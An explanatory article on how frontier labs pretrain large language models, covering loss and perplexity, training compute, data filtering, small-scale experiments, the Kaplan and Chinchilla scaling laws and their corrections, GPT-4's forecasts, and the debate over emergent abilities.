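# Pretraining research at frontier AI labs and its part in rapid gains in coding, mathematics and research

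## What pretraining is and what a pretraining research team does

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage in making a large language model. A neural network learns to predict what comes next in trillions of words of web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. Later stages turn the network into an assistant that follows instructions, reasons at length and uses tools such as a web browser.

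In the years to 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others became much better at programming, mathematics and research. OpenAI, for one, credits pretraining with a large part of the gain. This is hard for outsiders to check because the companies publish little about how they pretrain, and a finished model's performance reflects every stage of training combined. The public evidence consists of experiments by academic and open-source groups, a few training runs with full technical reports, and some numbers the companies chose to release.

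### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. A fixed scheme called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. Its list of possible tokens had about 50,000 entries for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 100,000 for GPT-4, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. At each position in a text, the model gives every token on the list a probability of coming next. The right answer is the token that actually comes next, so nobody has to label the data, which is why the method can use so much of it.

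The loss measures how well the predictions went. For each token, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take its natural logarithm, and drop the minus sign; then average over the text. Suppose that a model meets the sentence "The cat sat down", cut into four tokens, with these invented probabilities:

| Token that came next | Probability the model gave it | Minus the logarithm |
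|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| cat | 0.02 | 3.912 |
| sat | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| down | 0.50 | 0.693 |

The last column adds up to 8.294, so the loss is 8.294 / 4, or about 2.07. Nearly half of it comes from "cat", to which the model gave a low probability. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 7.95. This means the model's uncertainty was, on average, about the same as in a choice among eight equally likely tokens. A model that gave equal probability to each of 100,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 100,000 and a loss of about 11.5.

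Both figures depend on the tokenizer. If another scheme cut "down" into two pieces and the model gave the whole sentence the same probability, the total would still be 8.294, but over five tokens. The loss would drop to 1.66 and the perplexity to 5.25, although the model would predict no better. Bits per byte avoids this problem. It is calculated by dividing the total by the natural logarithm of 2, which converts it to bits (11.97), and then by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters. "The cat sat down" takes 16 bytes with its spaces, so the result is about 0.75 bits per byte under either scheme. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) reports that Meta changed tokenizers between Llama 2 and Llama 3, and that the average English token grew from 3.17 to 3.94 characters. Losses per token from the two generations therefore can't be compared directly.

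Researchers measure loss on held-out data, text they kept out of training, because a model can lower its loss on its training text just by memorising it.

Learning to predict the next token can produce skill at mathematics and code because those skills help with some predictions. A model is more likely to give a high probability to the right token after "17 × 24 =" if it can multiply, and it can better predict the next line of a program if it keeps track of what the variables hold. Text contains many such cases, and a model that has used up the easy gains from grammar and common phrases can lower its loss further only by getting better at them. This makes it plausible that lower loss brings new abilities, but it isn't enough to predict which abilities will appear or at what loss.

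### Parameters, tokens and compute

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Training changes them in small steps. At each step, the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and the training program works out how a slight change in each parameter would have altered the loss. A rule called the optimiser then adjusts every parameter to reduce the loss. Training the largest version of Llama 3 took somewhat more than a million of these steps, with up to 16 million tokens in each.

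The amount of arithmetic follows a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

In *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, Dwarkesh Patel explains the 6. Making a prediction takes 2 operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Finding the corrections takes 4 more, because the calculation runs back through every layer and computes two sets of quantities at each, one for the layer's parameters and one for its inputs. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those count.

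The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.79 × 10^25 operations (FLOP), and Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25. Most training is done on graphics processors (GPUs), and Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Each carried out about 400 trillion useful operations a second. If all of them had run at that rate without a break, training would have taken about 67 days.

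### From base model to finished model

Pretraining produces a base model. The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that document the whole path from base model to finished system. Its report *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the schedule for a model with 32 billion parameters. The model first trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text and code. In mid-training, it continued next-token prediction on 100 billion tokens that the team had chosen for code, mathematics and question answering. The institute's previous report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), describes the purpose of mid-training as adding new knowledge and patching weak spots. The Olmo 3 model then trained on a further 100 billion tokens, including many long documents, to learn to handle long inputs.

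In post-training, the model first imitated worked examples, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning, in which it attempted tasks and the training program adjusted it based on its scores. On a cluster of 1,024 H100s, training through the end of the long-document stage took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9.

A base model can continue any text. It will write a likely second half for half a proof or program, and it will often solve a problem that follows several solved ones. But it does not reliably answer questions. It may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Meta describes its base model as rich in knowledge of language but not yet able to follow instructions or behave like an assistant.

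A base model and the finished model trained from it can score very differently. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the Olmo 3 base model scored 43.8%, and the finished reasoning model, in its later 3.1 version, scored 96.2%. The gap does not cleanly measure what post-training taught, because Ettinger and colleagues tested the two models with different suites and the reasoning model writes out long chains of steps before it answers. OpenAI describes the later stages of training as eliciting abilities already present from pretraining, while Meta describes them as integrating new ones, such as tool use. Much of the dispute over how far pretraining explains recent progress depends on which description is more accurate.

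### The work

Anthropic's job advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Pre-training* lists research on model architecture, algorithms, data processing and optimisers, along with experiments and training infrastructure. Foreman (2026), who teaches pretraining at Argonne National Laboratory, says all of this work has one goal, the best model per GPU-hour. A pretraining result is useful if it gives a lower loss for the same compute, or the same loss for less compute.

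**Data.** Raw web text is mostly repetition, menus and advertising. For Llama 3, Meta removed duplicate pages, then near-duplicate documents, then any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. The team then wrote down its quality requirements, had its previous model, Llama 2, judge a sample of the remaining pages against them, and trained a much smaller model to imitate those judgements on the full collection. Similar filters selected pages with code and mathematical reasoning. The final mix was roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. Meta attributes Llama 3's gains mainly to better data and larger scale, and says that the architecture hardly changed.

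Intuition is a poor guide to which text makes good training data. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training its small open model SmolLM3, warns that training heavily on scientific papers can make small models worse, even though the papers seem like ideal training text. This is probably because they are so specialised and uniform in style.

**Architecture.** Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each token draws on earlier tokens through an operation called attention. Attention takes more computation as texts grow, since each token draws on all the tokens before it. Ettinger and colleagues limited attention to a window of 4,096 tokens in three out of every four layers of Olmo 3 and kept full attention in the rest. Near the end of a 65,000-token document, this cuts the attention computation in a windowed layer by a factor of about sixteen. The model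 could miss something far back in the text as a result, and the team has to find out by experiment whether it does.

**Optimisers and learning rates.** The learning rate sets how far the optimiser moves the parameters at each step. Too low a rate wastes compute, and too high a rate can wreck the model. Meta raised it gradually over the first 8,000 steps of the large Llama 3 run and planned to lower it slowly afterwards to a hundredth of its peak. That run used AdamW, for years the standard optimiser. Inventors of rival optimisers have often claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times faster. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) compared ten optimisers, tuned each with equal care, and found that most of the claimed advantage came from comparisons with badly tuned AdamW.

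No team can afford to try all its ideas at full size, so researchers train small models that differ in one respect and compare them. Hugging Face uses the term "derisking" for its rule of testing every change before adopting it. Each change that helps becomes part of the baseline for the next test. Meta found a way to evaluate new datasets that takes less compute than training a model from scratch. It took an 8-billion-parameter model that was halfway through training and completed the training on 40 billion tokens, 30% of them from the new dataset. Meta considered the dataset worth having if the model's scores rose.

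Small models score no better than chance on hard benchmarks, so two recipes can look identical even when one is better. Ettinger and colleagues therefore measure bits per byte on the correct answer to each question. A model may start to give the right answer a higher probability while still picking the wrong one. Bits per byte shows this improvement long before the benchmark score changes. In the largest of these experiments, they trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens.

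Pretraining teams have to split large models across many chips and keep those chips busy. The 405 billion parameters of Meta's model take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, and training needs memory for much more than the parameters. Meta split the model several ways at once. Groups of 8 chips shared the arithmetic inside each layer, 16 such groups each held different layers, and 128 of the resulting blocks worked on different text in parallel, for a total of 16,384 chips (8 × 16 × 128). Every split makes some chips wait. At the start of a batch, for example, the chips that hold the last layers have nothing to do until the first layers have finished. Meta got 41% of the chips' theoretical speed at this scale, against 43% with half as many chips. Over a 67-day run, that difference is worth about three days of the whole cluster's time.

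**Watching the run.** Over one 54-day period, Meta counted 466 interruptions to training, about one every three hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and the team traced roughly 78% of those to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. One failure can stop all the chips because they work in step. Automatic restarts from saved copies handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to step in substantially only three times. The hardware did useful training more than 90% of the time. Chips slowed slightly in the midday heat, and the site's power draw could change by tens of megawatts when they all paused together.

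Some faults harm a model without crashing the training run. Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3 after 1 trillion of its planned 11 trillion tokens because the model was doing worse than it should have. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of the company's account, the engineers had spread each layer over several chips and started every chip from the same random seed, when each needed its own. Anthropic hires engineers to handle such problems. Its job posting *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* includes being on call during launches, even on evenings and weekends, and debugging anything from network faults to odd training behaviour.

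### Why a small success can fail at full size

Sometimes the benefit is real but shrinks as models grow. The best of the optimisers that Wen and colleagues tested was 1.4 times faster than AdamW in a model of 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion. Frontier models are hundreds of times larger than that, and these two results aren't enough to tell whether any advantage remains at that size.

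In other cases, the change fixes a weakness in the small model that the larger model doesn't have. In one test, Meta added the practice problems of two mathematics benchmarks to the last phase of training. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8k, which consists of school word problems, and by 6.4% on MATH. The 405-billion-parameter model hardly improved. A team that had tested only the small model would have overestimated the value of the change for the larger one.

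Large models can also become unstable where small ones with the same settings train smoothly. The loss spikes and may not come back down. Reproducing these failures at full size is too expensive to be a practical way to study them. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) reproduced the same instabilities in small models by raising the learning rate, and found that the remedies that had worked in large models worked there too. In two cases, they could predict an instability before it appeared from how certain internal quantities grew with model size.

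Small trials can also miss faults in the code and arithmetic used for training. A trial that fits on one chip never runs the code that splits a model over many chips, and rounding errors that don't show up in a short run can accumulate in a long one. In the common 16-bit number format, the gap between neighbouring values widens as the values grow. Past 2,048 the gap is 2, so a running total that grows by 1 at a time stops at 2,048. Patel repeats a story, from someone he doesn't name, that an error of this type spoiled the early training of GPT-4. The story is hearsay, but the arithmetic is correct and other training runs face the same risk.

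Teams respond by testing a promising change at several sizes to see how its benefit varies with scale. Often they fit a scaling law, a formula for how loss falls with model size, data and compute, and extend the curve to check whether the change should still help at larger scales. They also combine changes one at a time, since two that help separately may interfere with each other. To find faults in the training system, Meta trained the same model with different ways of splitting it across chips and compared the losses, which should have matched. A mismatch indicated a numerical bug. These tests can't settle whether a new recipe will work at full size, because its first full-size trial is usually the run itself.

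### How much compute goes into experiments

All this testing is expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimated how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024. Press reports of investor documents gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the spread was two years and so raised the research figure to $2 billion, for a total of about $5 billion on research and development. It estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced in the year to March 2025 cost around $500 million, a tenth of that total. The rest went on experiments at various sizes, artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released.

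Both the total spending and the cost of the final runs are uncertain in this estimate. The investor documents dated from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter were projections. GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive of the runs, and Epoch AI estimated that it used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of these ranges give a cost of $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, but even the higher cost, which would by itself more than double the final runs' share of spending, would leave that share a minority.

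Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, also estimated the share spent on final runs at two Chinese companies, using compute spending disclosed in their stock-market filings. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. They point out that spending overstates how much computation is done in experiments, because chips sit idle more often between trials than during a large run. The figures don't isolate pretraining, because a "final run" here includes post-training and the remaining spending covers research of every kind. OpenAI has since committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and the 2024 split may not hold at that scale.

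The proportions look different for smaller projects. Trials and debugging for SmolLM3 used over 160,000 GPU-hours, more than half as much as the final run, according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, another summary of Hugging Face's account. The final run therefore used somewhat under two thirds of the total. Hugging Face could start from recipes that others had tested and published. A frontier lab has fewer to borrow, which may explain part of the difference, though Denain and Wu looked for the same pattern among their three companies and found the evidence inconclusive.

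### What laboratories publish

The Allen Institute releases nearly everything, including training data, code, logs, and copies of the model from every stage of training. Meta released the finished Llama 3 models with a long report on its methods, including the failures and the proportions of the data mix. Outsiders can study these models and copy much of the method, but they can't repeat the training run without the training text, which Meta didn't release.

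OpenAI and Anthropic disclose far less about pretraining. Anthropic's job advertisements show that it has separate groups for tokens, architectures and systems, and one describes a post-training team that turns the base models into the Claude that customers use, but they contain no results. The obvious reason is commercial rivalry, since competitors could use any published method that reduces compute by a tenth. When OpenAI released a series of its loss figures, it said that the decision had taken some thought because competitors would learn where it stood. It measured those losses on internal code, which other laboratories cannot use to test their models.

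## How Chinchilla and GPT-4 were planned from small experiments

A team with a fixed amount of training compute has to decide how large a model to build. Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so a model twice as large can train on only half as much text. To find the best balance between model size and amount of text, the team fits a scaling law to the losses of many small models and extrapolates it to the size of the planned run.

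DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used such formulas to choose the size of Chinchilla in 2022. OpenAI used them to forecast GPT-4's loss and some of its coding results before the model finished training. Both models are long out of date, but their developers published more about this kind of planning than frontier laboratories usually do now.

### Kaplan's power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law, which means that multiplying the model's size by a given factor always multiplied the loss by another fixed factor. With plenty of text, the law for a model of N parameters was:

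L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model grows from 1 million parameters to 2 million or from 500 million to 1 billion. A similar law held for compute, with an exponent of 0.050, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. The large constant depends on the tokenizer and has no meaning outside these experiments.

A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Researchers forecast by extending that line, but it may bend beyond the last measurement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that the slope can differ between experimental regimes and recommends treating any such law as a local fit.

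Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that, for the best results, model size should grow as compute to the power 0.73 and data as compute to the power 0.27. With ten times the compute, a team would make its model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on 300 billion tokens, and DeepMind trained Gopher (280 billion parameters) on the same number. Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion parameters) was trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

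### Three estimates of the best split

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind re-examined how to split a compute budget between model size and training data. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split by three methods.

One method used the training curves. The team trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and recorded the loss throughout. For each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the model with the lowest loss, and then fitted a power law relating the size of these models to compute.

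In another method, the team chose nine fixed compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 operations, and trained models of many sizes with each. Loss was higher for models that were too small for the budget, because they lacked capacity, and for models that were too large, because they saw too little text. The team fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget to find the model size with the lowest loss.

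The remaining method fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs. The exponents from the three methods were close to one another and far from Kaplan's:

| Method | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

These results imply that a team with ten times the compute should increase both model size and data by a factor of about 3.2. The fixed-budget method gave similar exponents for a dataset made only of code from GitHub (0.53 and 0.47). For Gopher's budget, the methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters, at most about a quarter of Gopher's size. This was a long extrapolation, since Gopher's budget was about 190 times the largest in the fixed-budget experiments.

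### Working the formula

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by the limited amount of training text. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

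With a fixed budget C, choosing N also settles D, because D = C/6N. Suppose the team makes the model 1% larger. The size penalty shrinks by about α percent, but the model now sees 1% less text, so the data penalty grows by about β percent. At the best split, the gain and the cost cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Substituting D = C/6N and solving gives:

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

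If α and β were equal, both exponents would be exactly one half, and size and data would grow in equal proportion. The fitted values are close enough that this is roughly true.

DeepMind tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as Gopher. The formula gives these losses for the two models:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
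|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Size penalty | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Data penalty | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's data penalty is nearly five times its size penalty. Cutting the model to a quarter of its size adds 0.031 to the loss, and training on the extra text subtracts 0.088, for a net improvement of about 0.06. Most of the total loss of about 2 is unavoidable, and the improvement is nearly a fifth of the part that better training could remove.

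### Chinchilla's test scores

Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests, often by a wide margin:

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions (factual recall, 5 examples given) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 79.2% | 80.8% |
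| High-school mathematics, within MMLU | 23.7% | 31.9% |
| College mathematics, within MMLU | 37.0% | 32.0% |

Professional forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla. Both Chinchilla and Gopher did poorly on MMLU's mathematics questions, where guessing gives 25%, and Chinchilla's lower score than Gopher's in college mathematics may be noise. Chinchilla also predicted code better, with 11% fewer bits per byte than Gopher on GitHub files, compared with 3.5% fewer on general web text. Hoffmann and colleagues caution that Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text, which may have included more of the test passages, so they put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench.

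Chinchilla and Gopher differed in more than size and amount of training data. For Chinchilla, DeepMind also switched from the Adam optimiser to AdamW, changed the tokenizer slightly and kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training. In a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimiser and the more precise copy clearly lowered the loss on their own. By the 6ND rule, Chinchilla also used about 17% more compute than Gopher. These differences probably explain some of the improvement but are unlikely to explain most of it. A more serious limitation is that DeepMind compared only two large runs, with none at intermediate sizes.

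### Why Kaplan's answer was different

The learning rate schedule turned out to explain very little of the difference between Kaplan's results and those of Hoffmann and colleagues, who had reasonably blamed it. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so a model stopped early had never had its learning rate lowered, and its loss was higher than it needed to be.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected the setup one step at a time. They used over 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. On a dataset of web text, the exponent for model size changed as follows:

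| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 |
| Counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 |
| Shortening the warm-up | 0.602 |
| Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 |

(Kaplan's uncorrected exponent was 0.88. The better-known 0.73 includes an adjustment for batch size.)

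Kaplan's team had left the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, out of its compute count. This hardly matters in a large model, but it understated the compute of the smallest ones by roughly 90%. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero, also lasted about 1.6 billion tokens in every run, which for a small model was as long as an entire efficient training run. Small models therefore needed extra text to get past the warm-up. As compute increased, the amount of text needed then seemed to grow little, so making the model larger looked like a better use of the extra compute.

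*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion, mainly by simulation. It uses the Chinchilla formula to generate losses for models of Kaplan's sizes and leaves out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, as Kaplan's team had done. The simulated data give an exponent close to 0.73. Each of these errors was largest in the smallest models, so each changed the slope of the line. Developers then extended that line to models a hundred times larger than any Kaplan's team had trained.

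### What Besiroglu and colleagues corrected

The Chinchilla paper had an error of its own. Its fitted formula implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, while its other two methods gave about 20, which was also roughly the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI investigated why. DeepMind hadn't released its data, so they reconstructed 240 of the runs from a chart, reading the model size and compute from each dot's position and the loss from its colour.

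They found two faults. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which sounds harmless, but D is so large that the rounding increases the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The program that fitted the constants had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs when it should have added them up. One of the lead authors of the Chinchilla paper confirmed this. The refitted formula is:

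L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 operations, the predicted best model size depends heavily on the formula's constants. The rounded constants give about 32 billion parameters, and the unrounded ones give 40 billion. The refitted formula gives 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, which is almost exactly the model that DeepMind built. The refitted formula also reduces Chinchilla's predicted advantage in loss over Gopher from about 0.06 to 0.03 (2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla).

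The early stop had also made the published result look far too precise. DeepMind gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the size exponent from this method, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the reconstruction with a more exact reading of the chart and put the exponent at about 0.50, with a range more than forty times as wide as DeepMind's. The main finding, that size and data should grow together, held up in these checks.

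### How small the experiments can be

These mistakes led many researchers to distrust fits based on models below about 100 million parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem is poor tuning rather than small size. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of learning rate and other settings at each size, they found no scaling law. With 64 combinations they found an imprecise one, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

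Small models need more tuning because a smaller share of settings works well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. This fits the finding by Porian's team that correcting the warm-up and optimiser lowered the loss substantially in small models but only slightly in larger ones. The extra tuning is practical on a small budget, because a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one GPU.

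The study doesn't show that a laboratory could plan a frontier run this way, because its largest model is thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. Lourie's team warns that small errors compound as a fit extends further. They recommend using small models mainly to learn which design works better as models grow. Their test case was the position of a transformer's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the model in a stable range. They correctly found which position works better at larger sizes, a question the field had originally taken years to settle.

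### GPT-4's forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts that covered a far greater difference in scale. The company trained a series of smaller models with the same methods as GPT-4 and measured their final loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of training. It then fitted a formula with compute as the only variable:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the loss that remains however much compute is added. The smaller models each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss shortly after the main run began, without using any results from that run, and reports that the forecast was highly accurate.

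A loss on internal code means little to anyone outside the company, so OpenAI also tried to forecast success on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work. OpenAI found that the average negative logarithm of the pass rate fell roughly as a power of compute. As an invented example, suppose this quantity is 2 for one problem and halves with each tenfold increase in compute. Over three such increases, it falls from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the pass rate rises from 14% to 37%, 61% and 78%. The negative logarithm is easier to extrapolate because it falls by the same factor each time, while the pass rate rises unevenly.

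For this forecast, the smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI recorded its predictions before training ended. It divided the problems into six groups by difficulty and published a chart for the third-easiest, where the prediction was very accurate. It says that the predictions were almost as accurate for four of the other five groups, and that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

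The forecasts left out the 15 hardest problems. Small models almost never solve these, and a pass rate too low to measure can't be extrapolated. This is a serious limit, because laboratories would most like forecasts for the problems their current models can't solve at all. OpenAI also gives an example of a trend that reversed. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its outcome, but GPT-4 did much better than any of them.

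OpenAI's evidence is weaker than DeepMind's in that outsiders can't repeat the fit. The company didn't disclose GPT-4's size or compute, and it charted the results on relative scales. It also chose which forecasts to publish.

### Sudden abilities

Although loss falls smoothly, performance on particular tasks often doesn't improve smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models' scores. If so, a laboratory could predict its next model's loss and still be surprised by what the model could do.

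Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their case. If a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right 70% of the time answers correctly about 3% of the time (0.7^10). That rises to 11% at 80% per token, 35% at 90% and 90% at 99%. Accuracy per token improves steadily, while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer's team plotted measures that give partial credit, most of the jumps disappeared, though they accepted that some real ones might remain.

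This explanation helps with forecasting only if the smooth quantity can be measured in small models, and even then the score may not improve with it. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to wrong answers. A small model might give the right answer a probability of 30% and the three others a little over 23% each, and so choose correctly. A larger model might give the right answer 40% but one of the wrong ones 45%, and so choose incorrectly even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the small model did.

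In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted task performance against loss instead of model size. Models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text from the same collection, performed the same when they had the same loss. On some tasks, performance began to improve only once loss fell below a certain threshold. These thresholds appeared even with measures that give partial credit, so scoring can't fully explain them. If the losses of all a laboratory's models are above the threshold for a task, the laboratory has no trend to extend on that task. The same difficulty applies to any claim that a given loss will produce a given ability, including those OpenAI has since made.

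### How well loss predicts scores

Across many models, lower loss goes with better scores. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compares benchmark results with bits per character, a measure similar to bits per byte. The correlation was −0.95 for TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, −0.89 for MMLU and −0.88 for HellaSwag. These correlations are negative because fewer bits mean better prediction. The paper also reports linear relationships for coding and mathematics and calls the pattern a universal principle, but a correlation between models is not enough to support that conclusion. Developers who lower the loss usually improve the data and training in other ways too, and some of those changes could raise scores directly.

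Predicting the next model's score on a particular task is harder. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on how task performance changes with loss. Extrapolation is possible when the scores follow a straight line after a simple transformation, but they found a close fit in only 39% of cases. Seemingly minor changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend.

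Some of this conflict goes away if the training data stay the same. Du's team held the data, tokenizer and architecture fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that equal loss meant equal ability even when the architecture and tokenizer changed, as long as the data didn't. But data selection is a large part of pretraining research, as Meta's account of Llama 3 showed. A new data mix can improve a model's mathematics without much reducing its loss on ordinary web text, so loss on one type of text can be a poor measure of the change's value. In work by Liu and colleagues, cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), even models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks.

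Recent methods use more information than the average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a small neural network that forecasts a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual method of fitting an S-shaped curve. The network can also handle tasks on which performance levels off or gets worse as models grow. Its training data came entirely from openly available models, so it is unclear how well it would work for a frontier model with abilities that no open model has.

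### What has changed since Chinchilla

Many developers now deliberately depart from Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, which doesn't include the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A popular model may process trillions of tokens for its users, and each token takes about 2 operations per parameter. Training a smaller model for longer can therefore use less compute overall.

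Under the refitted formula, a model half Chinchilla's size, with 35 billion parameters, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens to reach the same predicted loss. Training it would take about 30% more compute, or 1.8 × 10^23 extra operations, but each token it processed afterwards would take 70 billion fewer operations. The smaller model would therefore use less compute in total after processing about 2.5 trillion tokens. The exact figures depend on uncertain constants, but the reasoning is the same as in Sardana and colleagues (2024), which *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) cites in support of training smaller models for longer. The 2026 paper also cites Gadre and colleagues, who found that scaling laws still predict well for models trained well past the optimum.

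Actual models have gone further than this example. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter in its main training stage alone, and Meta's largest Llama 3 model on about 39. A 2024 study by Bi and colleagues, cited by Besiroglu and colleagues, found that the best ratio is lower for better data. The original constants come from dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and from runs that mostly used each piece of text only once. A team that trains a mixture-of-experts model, or that has too little new text and must repeat some, needs to fit its own constants.

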